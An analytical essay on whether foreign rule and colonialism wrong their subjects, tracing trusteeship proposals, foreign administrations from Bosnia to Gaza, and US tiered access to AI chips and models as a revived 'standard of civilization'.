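In *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, Renzo (2019) objects that forced association cannot be the distinctive wrong of colonialism, because annexation involves it too. His example is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, which he says no commentator had called colonial. The example is less convincing now that the historian Timothy Snyder, among others, has called Russia's wider invasion of Ukraine in 2022 a colonial war, but the distinction between annexation and colonialism is still useful.

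Renzo says that a self-governing people must act as a group through its own institutions, and its decisions must come from its members. Annexation ends its existence as a separate group, which he compares to putting a person in a coma. Under colonialism the group survives, but outsiders decide what it does, as a hypnotist controls a person who is still awake. The outsiders also have legal authority to do this, so a colony has no right to demand an apology, as an independent state could if a neighbour controlled it by rigging its elections.

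To explain why this should matter to individuals, Renzo imagines an outsider who forces a couple to raise their children the way the husband privately prefers. The husband gets what he wanted but still has a complaint, because he wanted to decide with his wife. In the same way, a colonial governor wrongs even those subjects who would have chosen his policies. Letting local rulers make most of the decisions does not remove the wrong. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the governor of Tanganyika, set up local authorities under traditional leaders, hoping to draw Africans into their own government. Renzo thinks this would have wronged them even if it had worked, because the British would still have controlled the outcome.

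The comparison with hypnosis is partly misleading, because a hypnotist interferes with a person's thinking, whereas most colonial subjects knew what they wanted and officials overruled them. A better comparison is with an adult whose guardian signs contracts in his name. It supports the same conclusion, because the man has not made those contracts even if they are good ones.

Weltman points out that a wrong could be present in every colony without being unique to colonies. A critic of the permission premise therefore needs to show only that a benign colony wrongs its subjects in some way, and can leave open whether annexation and colonialism wrong people in different ways.

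### Unchecked power

In the republican tradition of political thought, domination means being subject to a power that can interfere at will, whether or not it does. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because his good treatment depends on the master staying kind. By this standard, a benign colonial government is objectionable if nothing but its officials' good character keeps it benign.

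Bufacchi, in *Colonialism, Injustice, and Arbitrariness*, argues that arbitrary power is the distinctive injustice of colonialism and that violence entrenched it. His main evidence comes from the English sugar islands of the Caribbean. In 1661 the assembly of Barbados passed an act stating that slaves needed protection from the arbitrary and cruel will of their masters, yet a master who killed a slave while punishing him still went free. Bufacchi criticizes other philosophers for treating such violence as incidental. His account fits Barbados well, but the benign colony has no such violence, so his argument there would have to rest on the officials' power alone.

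How much that power dominates people depends on what limits it. The political theorist Frank Lovett, on whom Bufacchi draws, calls power arbitrary to the extent that no effective and commonly known rules, procedures or goals constrain it from outside. By this definition, officials who had to obey published laws, enforced by independent judges, would have little arbitrary power, even if their subjects had no part in writing those laws. A critic can answer that people are secure only when they can remove the judges and legislators, but that makes the domination objection the same as the democratic one.

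### Is there any extra wrong?

In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, Valentini doubts that colonialism involves a distinctive procedural wrong. She imagines Sweden peacefully taking over Canada and governing it justly, with full political rights for Canadians, and asks who would suffer the wrong that Ypi describes.

If Sweden took over Canada, the lack of consent might not be enough to show that individual Canadians were wronged. Most Swedes never consented to the Swedish state either, and a policeman does not need an attacker's consent to stop him. Canada might not be wronged as a collective either. If collectives have a claim against being taken over regardless of how they treat their members, a tyrannical state could complain about a takeover that its own subjects wanted. Valentini thinks collectives matter only to the extent that they serve the legitimate interests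 of individuals.

Valentini explains in two ways the feeling that Sweden would still be wrong to take over Canada. The feeling may be mistaken, because people learned to distrust takeovers from real ones, which are usually violent and greedy. Or Canadians may have a legitimate interest in their collective decisions, either because they want to be makers of their institutions or because ignoring those decisions is disrespectful, as jumping a queue is in Britain. But she thinks this interest counts only if the society is reasonably just, and many colonized societies probably were not. She concludes that colonialism had no procedural wrong of its own, and that a takeover that makes a society more just cannot be wrongful.

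Renzo answers that both the group and its members suffer the wrong, as a family and its members do when someone overrides their decision. Valentini's condition about justice is also awkward because, as she acknowledges, the colonizers were probably not reasonably just either. Britain in 1850 denied the vote to all women and most men, so by her condition a fairer neighbour could have annexed it without wronging the British, as long as it behaved well. Anyone who finds this hard to accept has a reason to think that a people's claim to govern itself does not depend on its already being just.

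Weltman (2024) argues in *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism* that real colonialism was wrong because of its terrible effects, and that a colony without them need not be wrong. Suppose a famine drives a group of Afghans to take over part of Colorado to grow food, and they govern it democratically and protect everyone's rights. He thinks the Coloradans might not have the kind of complaint that actual colonial subjects had.

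Weltman argues that a strong right to self-determination would protect too much, because it would let a rich country close its borders or refuse to share its wealth, or let the country's wealthiest region secede to avoid taxes. This argument will persuade cosmopolitans, who believe that borders have no basic moral importance. Others can reply that a right may protect strongly against conquest but only weakly against taxation, just as a person's right to refuse a forced marriage does not exempt them from income tax.

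Weltman also cites the Indian National Congress's 1930 declaration of independence as an argument from effects. But in the sentence he quotes, the drafters accused Britain of having "deprived the Indian people of their freedom" before turning to economic exploitation, so they treated the loss of freedom as a complaint in itself. Moore has a similar objection to views like Weltman's and Valentini's. She thinks the injustice of colonialism, like that of slavery, is one of the fixed points by which people test moral theories.

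### Three harder colonies

Changing the benign colony shows what each objection depends on. The table gives the effect of three changes.

| Objection | Subjects get full votes in the ruler's parliament | Most subjects welcome the rule | It replaces a brutal autocrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, if rights are secure | Still none | Still none | Still none |
| They have no vote | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
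| They cannot affirm the institutions | Remains while they feel alienated | Disappears if they are free to dissent | Gives way for a time |
| Outsiders imposed the terms | Remains for the takeover, but can fade | Disappears if they agreed beforehand to equal terms | Remains |
| The people do not author their decisions | Becomes the loss of a separate people | Remains for those who want to decide together | Remains |
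| The rulers' power is unchecked | Shrinks | Remains | Remains |

The democratic objection cannot explain what is wrong with foreign rule once the ruled have equal votes. Stilz imagines that France had annexed Libya in 2011 after overthrowing Muammar Qaddafi, and had given all Libyans equal rights and votes. Libyans could still object that they had not chosen to join France. A joint referendum would not help, since the French would outnumber them. A defender of the democratic view might demand a separate Libyan vote, but this assumes that Libyans are a people with a claim of their own, which individual voting rights cannot establish. Ireland elected members to the British parliament from 1801 until independence in 1922, and many Irish people still wanted to leave. Ireland had only about a hundred of more than 650 seats, so the British majority could overrule it on any Irish question, and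 votes reduced domination without ending it.

Equal votes can, over time, make up for rule that began unjustly. Ypi thinks France no longer commits a colonial injustice against Guadeloupe and Martinique, whose people are full French citizens. Césaire sponsored the 1946 law that made them departments of France. Stilz similarly considers Hawaii's old claim to independence superseded, because more than nine in ten voters there approved statehood in 1959. But the ballot did not offer independence, and Native Hawaiians were by then a minority. A ruler can therefore get a contented majority by changing who lives in the territory, which strengthens Moore's case for counting the taking of land as a separate wrong.

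The welcomed colony is the hardest case for Stilz's theory. She does not require full democracy, only enough freedom for people to dissent without fear, so a colony with a free press and a willing majority could be legitimate even if its subjects had no vote. She would test their willingness with repeated, well-supervised plebiscites. Scattered opponents would have no claim to a state of their own. Renzo thinks colonial rule still wrongs those subjects who are committed to deciding together, though not those who lack this commitment. A republican would add that gratitude does not protect the subjects unless they can dismiss their rulers once it ends. None of this supports the permission premise, and neither does Mayotte's vote to stay French.

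The hardest case for critics of foreign rule is when it replaces a brutal autocrat. Valentini would find nothing wrong with the replacement itself. Stilz puts basic rights before affirmation when the two conflict, so she allows foreign rule to be "provisionally legitimate" until the people can sustain a minimally just government. She would have an impartial international body, not the ruler, judge when they are ready. Weltman fairly replies that anyone who thinks colonialism is always wrong will find her exception as unacceptable as his own view.

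Ypi and Renzo do not make this exception. Ypi compares the new rulers to parents who end their child's forced marriage to a drunken bully by forcing the child to marry someone kinder. Renzo imagines a hypnotist who takes over another hypnotist's victim. In both examples the second act wrongs the victim, even though the victim was already unfree. Weltman objects that the second marriage is wrong because it is forced, not because of its terms, so Ypi is relying on a right to self-determination. He seems right, but a critic of colonialism who accepts that right can keep her conclusion.

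These examples also show that rescuing people is different from ruling them. The parents could end the first marriage and let their child choose, and someone could break the hypnotist's spell and leave. A foreign army can likewise remove a tyrant without taking his place. If it stays to rule, its defenders need another reason. They usually say that nobody local can govern, and the people may well disagree.

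Even if staying wrongs the ruled, it might still be justified. Ypi asks only what is wrong with colonialism, and she allows that a large enough gain in justice might offset the wrong of imposing it. To defeat the permission premise, a critic has to show that the wrong outweighs the benefit. This is difficult where the alternative is massacre, and much easier where foreigners would run the courts and the treasury better than local politicians. Most imperial governments claimed to offer better administration of this kind.

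## Why did arguments for foreign rule return after the Cold War?

After 1960 few politicians openly proposed ruling another country for its own good. The idea returned in the 1990s, when some governments collapsed and others killed their own citizens, so the alternative to foreign rule was sometimes massacre. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then gave powerful states a reason of their own to care who governed remote countries.

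### Collapsed states

Somalia's government fell in January 1991, and roughly 200,000 or more people died in the famine that followed, while militias fought over food. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers and militiamen killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days, and the United Nations withdrew most of its peacekeepers. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about eight thousand men and boys at Srebrenica, which the Security Council had declared a safe area.

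Fearon and Laitin (2004), in *Neotrusteeship and the Problem of Weak States*, attribute the disorder after the Cold War to long civil wars that had been accumulating since the 1950s, rather than to the end of the Cold War itself. Twenty-four civil wars were under way when they wrote, but there had been at least as many in the mid-1980s. The response to these wars had changed, however. The UN launched 13 peacekeeping missions between 1948 and 1987 and about 45 in the next decade and a half. Most of the early missions monitored a ceasefire line between two states, while most of the later ones tried to rebuild a country after a civil war.

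Fearon and Laitin argued that collapsed states harm many other countries, so rich states should share the expense of repairing them. This is a version of the self-defence argument, not a paternalistic one. An intervention to stop a massacre protects people from their killers, so it is not paternalistic either. It becomes paternalistic when the rescuers stay and choose laws and officials for the people they rescued.

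Some critics rejected the self-defence argument as well. Logan and Preble wrote in *Fixing failed states* that the belief in a global threat from failed states rests on "a sea of confusion". They have a point, since most collapsed states endangered mainly their own people and their neighbours. Afghanistan was the main exception, and its Taliban government had chosen to shelter al-Qaeda.

### Three proposals

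In 1992 Gerald Helman, a retired American diplomat, and the lawyer Steven Ratner proposed that the UN should place failed states under "conservatorship". The UN would advise governments that still functioned, take over some tasks from weaker ones by agreement, and govern directly where no state was left. They compared this to the guardianship that courts arrange for broken families or seriously ill people. The UN Charter forbids trusteeship over member states, so such direct rule would have required an amendment.

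Fearon and Laitin called foreign rule after the Cold War "neotrusteeship" or, more provocatively, "postmodern imperialism". Foreigners controlled the police, the budget and the law much as colonial rulers had, but several states and organizations shared the work, usually sought an international legal mandate, and wanted to leave quickly. Fearon and Laitin thought the UN was too slow to command such missions. They wanted a major power to lead, a new UN body to supervise it, and the rebuilt state to pay part of the cost from its taxes.

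Stephen Krasner, also a political scientist at Stanford, thought a formal return to trusteeship unlikely and proposed "shared sovereignty" as a more promising alternative (Krasner 2004, *The Hole in the Whole*). A recognized government would sign a contract giving outsiders authority over part of the state, such as a court or an oil fund, for an indefinite period. *Nunc Dimittis or Chief Cornerstone* (Duruigbo 2015) discusses Krasner's two main examples, a war crimes court that Sierra Leone set up with the UN and the Chad–Cameroon oil pipeline. Duruigbo credits Africans with helping to create the norm of shared sovereignty, rather than treating it as something outsiders imposed on them.

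Other writers openly defended empire. In 2002 Robert Cooper, a British diplomat who had advised Tony Blair, called for a new imperialism that believers in human rights could accept. He preferred voluntary forms, such as countries reforming to join the European Union. But he wanted Europeans to accept double standards, obeying the law among themselves and using force and deception against more old-fashioned states. Mill had made the same distinction between civilized nations and barbarians.

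In *Empire Lite* (2003), the Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff argued that nation-building in Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan was imperial, and that foreign powers were wrong to do it cheaply while pretending that local people were in charge. The British historian Niall Ferguson, in *Colossus* (2004), argued that some countries would do better under decades of foreign rule than they had as independent states. He thought Americans undermined themselves by promising to leave soon, because local people would not risk cooperating with a ruler who was about to go.

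The American political scientist Bruce Gilley went furthest, claiming in "The Case for Colonialism" (*Third World Quarterly*, 2017) that Western colonialism had generally benefited its subjects and that they had accepted it as legitimate. As evidence that they had accepted it, he pointed out that people had moved to colonial towns, used colonial schools and joined colonial armies. He proposed that weak states invite Western countries to govern again, perhaps in small leased territories.

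Thousands of people signed petitions against Gilley's article, and 15 of the journal's 34 board members resigned, saying reviewers had rejected it. The publisher said it had passed peer review, but withdrew it after the editor received threats of violence. Another journal printed it in 2018. The critics' better objection was that Gilley gave little weight to atrocities. His evidence that colonial rule was legitimate is also weak, because a family can send its children to the only school in town without agreeing to the government that runs it.

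| Premise | Temporary administration | Shared sovereignty | Liberal empire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Incapacity | Kept, but about the state | Kept, for particular institutions | Kept |
| Benefit | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Trust | Kept, with an international mandate | Partly replaced by a contract | Kept |
| Exit | Kept, though Fearon and Laitin doubt it | Dropped | Postponed, in Ferguson's case for decades |
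| Permission | Kept where no government can consent | Replaced by a government's consent | Kept, except for Gilley's new colonies |

Krasner can drop the premise that foreign rulers will leave, because a country that consents may accept an open-ended arrangement. But the consent comes from a government, which may not speak for its people, and the agreement is hard to enforce. Chad agreed to spend most of its oil revenue on areas such as health and education in return for World Bank support, then loosened the rules once the money arrived. In 2008 it repaid the Bank's loan early and ended the arrangement. *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States* argues that such arrangements usually have to earn their legitimacy mainly by performing well, which makes consent less important in practice than in Krasner's theory.

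### Foreign administrations in practice

The agreement that ended the Bosnian war in 1995 created a High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace. Two years later, at a conference in Bonn, foreign governments recognized this official's power to impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. High Representatives used it to choose Bosnia's flag and to introduce common car number plates, which made travel safer because plates no longer showed which side a driver came from. In 2004 the High Representative Paddy Ashdown, a former British party leader, dismissed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials in one day. They had no right of appeal, and the Council of Europe's constitutional experts objected to this in 2005.

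After NATO's war with Serbia in 1999, the first regulation of the UN mission in Kosovo gave the mission's head all legislative and executive authority, including control of the courts. The UN later adopted a policy of "standards before status", under which Kosovo had to build good institutions before anyone would discuss its independence. In March 2004, riots killed nineteen people. The next year a UN envoy reported that progress on the standards was uneven but recommended starting talks on status anyway. Unrest therefore seems to have done more than good government to bring about the talks.

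East Timor is the most favourable case for foreign rule. In August 1999, after twenty-four years of Indonesian occupation, 78.5 per cent of its voters chose independence over autonomy within Indonesia. They had also agreed to UN rule, because the agreement behind the ballot provided that the UN would take over if they rejected autonomy. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than a thousand people and burned most of the towns. The UN governed until independence in May 2002 and kept a smaller peacekeeping mission there until 2005. Fighting within the security forces brought peacekeepers back in 2006, but the country has since held free elections and changed governments peacefully.

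Iraqis had no such vote. After the 2003 invasion, the Coalition Provisional Authority, under the American diplomat Paul Bremer, claimed all the executive, legislative and judicial power it needed. It dissolved the army, removed senior members of the former ruling party from public jobs, and opened most of the economy to foreign owners. In 2005 American auditors reported that the Authority had not properly accounted for $8.8 billion of Iraqi money.

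Bremer wanted to delay national elections, partly because Iraq had no reliable voter lists. Ali al-Sistani, the country's leading Shia cleric, had ruled in June 2003 that only elected Iraqis could write the constitution, and tens of thousands of people marched for early elections the following January. The occupiers, who had promised democracy, were resisting a demand for elections. Bremer left in June 2004, and Iraqis voted seven months later.

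Burke's worry about accountability applies to all of these administrations. Fearon and Laitin report that several UN police officers in the Balkans were running a sex-trafficking ring. They explain that oversight stays weak because governments are less willing to send troops the more they risk exposure and prosecution. The best-monitored missions they found were Russian ones in former Soviet republics, because the Security Council distrusted Russia. They thought UN observers had helped to make Russia give up its ambitions in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia. In 2008 Russia went to war with Georgia and recognized Abkhazia as independent, and in 2009 it vetoed an extension of the observers' mandate.

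### Does outside imposition produce democracy?

In *Forced to Be Free*, Monten and Downes examined seventy twentieth-century cases in which one state forcibly removed another's leader. Governments tend to intervene in troubled places, so Monten and Downes matched each target with similar states that had kept their leaders instead of simply comparing it before and after. They report in *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* that, on average, the targets became little more democratic. Democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones.

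Removing a leader without changing institutions worked worst. Building new institutions, such as by sponsoring elections, worked only in countries that were already fairly rich and homogeneous or had been democratic before. Japan and West Germany had industrial economies after 1945, and France and Belgium were recovering democracies they had lost. Poor, divided states are the easiest to invade and the least likely to become democratic afterwards. Foreign rule therefore succeeds mostly where the claim that a people cannot govern themselves is weakest.

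Peceny (2014) points out in *Article Review 26* that Downes and Monten's full list of 107 cases since 1816 leaves out Bosnia and other places where outsiders helped to settle a civil war, several of which became democracies. The list includes only cases in which foreigners removed the leader and the state remained formally sovereign. Their estimate for institution-building is positive, though in the matched comparison it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Their study is good evidence against invading a country to democratize it, but weaker evidence against UN administration.

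Newer work supports this distinction. Downes's *Catastrophic Success* (2023), which covers two centuries, finds that imposed regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely. By contrast, a 2023 article by Robert Blair, Jessica Di Salvatore and Hannah Smidt on UN missions in Africa since the Cold War finds that countries became more democratic when their missions had a mandate to promote democracy. This was especially so where the UN helped to run elections and worked with the host government instead of bypassing it. The UN may send missions to countries with better prospects, although the researchers tried to correct for this. Neither finding supports the kind of rule that the paternalist argument defends, in which foreigners decide without the people's agreement.

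Interveners' motives explain part of the poor record. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that a government wanting a useful ally does better to support a friendly autocrat, or to design elections that its friends will win. Fearon and Laitin noted that local leaders also have bad incentives, since a leader protected by foreign troops may avoid building a capable army because the troops would then leave. Partly for this reason, they called the search for an early exit "delusional" in countries ruined by civil war. What happened in Afghanistan later supported their view. Its government collapsed in August 2021, after twenty years of American support and before the last American troops had left.

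### Objections

The British political scientist David Chandler argued from his study of Bosnia that foreign officials kept Bosnians dependent and then cited their dependence as a reason to stay. In *Empire in Denial* (2006) he added that Western governments describe such control as partnership, so that local politicians take the blame for decisions they did not make. Defenders reply that Bosnia has not gone back to war and that nationalist politicians blocked reforms which most Bosnians wanted. But foreign troops could have kept the peace without anyone having the power to dismiss elected officials, so the absence of war does little to justify that power.

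William Bain, another scholar of international relations, objected to trusteeship even when it works. In *Between Anarchy and Society* (2003) he argued that it treats some people as the wards of others and so denies their equal dignity. One reply is that the people of East Timor had voted for a process that included UN rule, so accepting help did not make them wards. This answers Bain for East Timor but not for Iraq. Neta Crawford raised a similar point in reply to Downes by asking what would follow if imposed democracy worked. Evidence that foreign rule fails refutes the claim that it benefits the people ruled, but someone who objects only on that ground would have to support the next invasion if its prospects looked better.

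The legal scholar Stephen Holmes thought Iraq should not discredit every attempt to help build democracy from outside. In *Making Sense of Liberal Imperialism* (2007), he drew on Mill's view that democracy has preconditions but that people can sometimes create them. Holmes compared institutions to a tree that does not grow naturally in a region but survives once planted. Japan's 1947 constitution, which American officials drafted, fits the comparison well. But Japan already had parties and a parliament, and its people have kept the constitution by choice. Holmes also asked whether an occupier could get more democracy than it wanted, and Sistani's dispute with Bremer suggests that it can.

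### Bosnia and Gaza at the end of 2026

The governments that supervise the Bosnian peace planned to close the High Representative's office in 2007. In 2008 they replaced that date with two conditions and five objectives, one of which was a settlement over who owns state property. That question was still unresolved on 2 December 2026, when the acting High Representative, Louis Crishock, said that only the central state could resolve it, according to Sarajevo Times' *Crishock after the PIC Session* (2026).

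Crishock, an American diplomat, is Bosnia's High Representative because foreign governments could not agree on anyone else. Thirty-one years after the war, Bosnians still do not choose this official, who can overrule the people they elect. Crishock's predecessor, Christian Schmidt, announced his resignation in May, and Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) reports that talks on a successor failed in June. The United States backed an Italian diplomat whom some European states opposed (Mavrak, *Propao dogovor u BiH, objavljeno tko privremeno mijenja Christiana Schmidta*, 2026). The European Union and the United States both say they want the office closed, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026).

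After two years of war between Israel and Hamas, the UN Security Council authorized a foreign administration for Gaza. *Resolution 2803* (2025) welcomed a "Board of Peace", chaired by Donald Trump, as a transitional administration. The Board supervises a committee of "technocratic, apolitical" Palestinians who are to run daily services, and it may deploy an international force to demilitarize the territory. According to the United Nations (2025), 13 members voted in favour, and China and Russia abstained. The Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, welcomed the resolution, Hamas rejected it, and the people of Gaza were not asked to vote on it.

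The Council set both a deadline and a readiness test. Its authorization expires on 31 December 2027 unless it acts again, and the Board must report to it every six months. But the Board is to govern until the Palestinian Authority has "satisfactorily completed its reform program", and the Council did not say who decides when it has. After that, conditions "may finally be in place" for a path to Palestinian statehood. In 2024 the International Court of Justice had advised that an occupying power cannot attach conditions to the Palestinians' right to self-determination. Defenders can answer that the Board is not the occupying power, and that somebody has to organize the rebuilding of a ruined territory. Rebuilding is a good reason for temporary administration, but it does not explain why statehood should depend on a test.

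By December 2026, about halfway through the authorized period, the Board had governed very little. Its Palestinian committee was still waiting outside Gaza, and the Board's chief envoy, Nickolay Mladenov, told the Security Council that both Hamas and Israel were to blame, according to Naharnet's *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan* (2026). Israel had just agreed to a first deployment of the international force. *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says* (Cornwell, 2026) reported that up to 500 personnel would enter Rafah, a largely destroyed city under Israeli military control, within sixty days. Israel said the force's only task was to disarm Hamas, although the Council had also told the force to protect civilians and train a Palestinian police force.

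## Do tiers of access to advanced AI revive the standard of civilization?

The readiness tests in Kosovo and Gaza applied to territories under foreign administration. In the nineteenth century, European lawyers also tested states that still had their own rulers, by a standard they called civilization. A state that failed had fewer rights under international law and often had to accept foreign courts on its own soil. Since 2025 the United States has sorted countries, and at one point individual people, by how much access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) it allows them. Critics have called this a new legal hierarchy and a new colonialism.

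### The nineteenth-century test

James Lorimer, a Scottish law professor, set out the ranking most neatly in *The Institutes of the Law of Nations* (1883–84). He divided humanity into civilized, barbarous and savage peoples and assigned each a degree of recognition. The states of Europe and the Americas had full political recognition, and Turkey, Persia, China, Siam and Japan had partial recognition. Everyone else had only "natural or mere human recognition", so civilized states did not have to apply their law of nations to them. Lorimer thought a state could move up. If the Japanese kept progressing for another twenty years, he wrote, lawyers might have to consider recognizing Japan fully. But he regretted that Europe had admitted Turkey to its legal community in 1856, and he suspected that the Turks did not belong to the progressive races.

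John Westlake, who taught international law at Cambridge, offered a more practical test in 1894. When Europeans arrive among African or American tribes, he wrote, they need a government that lets them carry on the complex life they led at home, prevents European powers from fighting over the territory, and leaves the natives at least as secure as before. Whether the natives could supply such a government, or only Europeans could, was "the difference between civilisation and want of it". Westlake was asking mainly whether European visitors would be safe, so a people that had governed itself well for centuries could still fail his test.

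European powers and the United States enforced the ranking through what critics later called unequal treaties, which they imposed on China from 1842, on Siam from 1855 and on Japan in 1858. Foreigners in these countries answered to their own consuls under their own law, and the host government could not set its own tariffs. In 1886 the British steamer *Normanton* sank off Japan. The captain and the European crew escaped in the boats, and the Japanese passengers drowned. A British consular court in Kobe cleared the captain. After a public outcry, another British court convicted him and sentenced him to three months in prison.

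To meet the standard of civilization, Japan adopted a penal code drafted by a French jurist, a German-style constitution in 1889, and later a civil code that also borrowed heavily from Germany. In the 1880s its foreign minister proposed putting foreign judges in Japanese courts, and public outrage helped force him out. His successor tried a similar compromise and lost a leg when a nationalist threw a bomb at him. In 1894 Britain agreed to give up its consular courts once the new codes were in force, and the courts closed in 1899. Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911.

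Gerrit Gong, a scholar of international relations, reconstructed the test in *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society* (1984). To count as civilized, a state had to protect life, property and freedom of trade, especially for foreigners. It needed an organized bureaucracy that could defend it, published laws and working courts, and permanent diplomats. It also had to conform to the customs of the countries already considered civilized, which meant giving up practices such as polygamy. Some of these requirements would benefit almost anyone, but together they described a European state.

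The legal historian Antony Anghie argued in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005) that lawyers first described a gap between civilized and uncivilized peoples and then devised techniques for closing it, always by changing the uncivilized side. He also noted that they treated Asian and African rulers as sovereign enough to sign away their rights by treaty but not to keep them. In *Capitalism as Civilisation* (2020), Ntina Tzouvala found two conflicting arguments in the standard of civilization. The "logic of improvement" is that any people can gain equal rights by remaking itself as a modern capitalist state, while the "logic of biology" is that some peoples never can. Lawyers could switch between them, as Lorimer did with Japan and Turkey.

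By 1876, Japan had become enough like the Western powers that judged it to impose a treaty on Korea that gave Japan its own consular courts there. Yet in 1919, when Japan's delegates asked the Paris peace conference to write racial equality into the League of Nations Covenant, eleven of the seventeen votes were in favour, and Woodrow Wilson, in the chair, ruled that the proposal had failed for lack of unanimity. The League then graded its mandated territories by their stage of development.

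### How the United States has divided access to AI

Companies train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialized chips, most of them designed by American firms such as Nvidia. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), every advanced chip depends on American technology at some stage, so the United States claims a right to stop the sale of a chip made in Taiwan even if no American company takes part. Foreign firms comply because losing access to American customers, software and banks would ruin most of them.

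In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It put countries in three tiers:

- Top tier: eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could import chips almost without limit.
- Middle tier: most of the world could import about 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027.
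- Bottom tier: China, Russia, Iran and some twenty other countries under arms embargoes could import practically none.

A government in the middle tier could double its quota by agreeing to align its export controls with American security standards. Its companies could apply for more chips if they secured their data centres and promised not to use the chips to violate human rights, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). The official reason for the quotas was that Chinese firms were getting around earlier controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. But the department also wanted to keep the middle tier behind. The Diplomat quotes its statement that these countries could develop AI models "short of the frontier", and notes that a single American data centre already held 100,000 chips, twice the quota for a whole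 country.

The tiers never took full effect. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but that week Donald Trump's administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records. The Commerce Department promised a replacement. In January 2026 it replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of some chips to China, which the rule had placed in the bottom tier a year earlier.

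The next measure, on 12 June 2026, applied to finished AI models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees and others living in the United States, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials worried that a flaw might let adversaries get past a model's safeguards, but they and the company disagreed about how serious it was. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic cut off all its customers because it could not comply otherwise. The order came three days after Fable 5 went on sale and, as Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) notes, lasted eighteen days. Anthropic had long lobbied for strict controls on exporting AI technology to rivals, and Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by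 AI* described the company and the White House as less divided than they looked.

According to Völkerrechtsblog, the aims of the Diffusion Rule continued to govern decisions on chip licences after the rule ended. In January 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban exports of more advanced chips to China for two years and require congressional approval for individual licences. Companies in the former middle tier therefore have to plan their data centres around US rules that keep changing and over which they have no formal say.

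### Pax Silica and the Philippine site

The State Department has also formed a group of "trusted partners", which it calls Pax Silica, to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and AI. Seven countries signed its founding text in December 2025. In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, they say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to all the technologies of the AI economy. According to the Lowy Institute, the declaration is non-binding and has no enforcement mechanism. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). In that statement, governments commit to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing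 Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026 and agreed to host the group's first physical project, a 4,000-acre industrial hub at New Clark City, north of Manila. Reports soon followed that the Americans wanted the site to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for their staff. World Socialist Web Site's *Washington’s Pax Silica and the return of extraterritoriality in the Philippines* (2026) treated this as a revival of the old treaty privileges. The comparison fits the reported request, since the consular courts also let foreigners live under their own law. But The Next Web's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines* reports that Joshua Bingcang, the Philippine official in charge of the land, said "we did not agree to that". Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, said that reporters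 had taken his remarks out of context. Munoz, in *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the economic anchor of the US-Philippine alliance*, concludes that the hub will follow the ordinary Philippine rules for special economic zones, without immunity.

The governments have still not settled terms. Trump visited Manila in November 2026 and signed nothing on the hub, which President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said was not on the agenda. Docot (2026), in *Marcos*, reports that thousands protested, some because the project might displace farmers and the indigenous Aeta and strain a scarce water supply. Police detained at least 245. Philippine trade officials were still aiming for a framework by the end of the year, according to Smith (2026), in *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*, and opponents were asking the government to publish a draft. Smith notes that in 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected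 a treaty that would have kept American bases in the country.

### The tests compared

| | Standard of civilization | AI Diffusion Rule | June 2026 directive | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the test | European powers, their lawyers and the United States | US Commerce Department | US Commerce Department | US State Department, with members' agreement |
| What it measured | Courts, laws and the safety of foreigners | Alignment on export controls, and security of chips | Nationality | Useful industries and willingness to sign |
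| Could the ranked appeal? | No, only renegotiate | No | Foreign users could not | Members can bargain or leave |
| Could they pass? | Japan did, after 41 years | Partly, by agreement | No | Yes, by joining |
| Where it stands | Abandoned | Rescinded before enforcement | Ended after 18 days | Growing, but not binding |

The closest likeness is between Westlake's test, which was whether a government could keep Europeans safe, and the Commerce Department's test in the Diffusion Rule, which was whether a government could keep American chips safe. In both cases the stronger party granted another state rights according to how well that state's institutions could protect the stronger party's own people or technology. Neither test is paternalistic, since neither depends on what is good for the people being ranked.

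Both systems also lacked an impartial judge. Völkerrechtsblog points out that a middle-tier country had no right to an explanation and nowhere to appeal. The department invited public comments, but foreign governments had no real chance to dispute the basis of the ranking. They could in theory have complained to the World Trade Organization, whose rules allow exceptions for national security. A WTO panel has held that there are limits on when governments can invoke this exception, but no panel has considered AI chips, and the organization's appeals body has stopped working.

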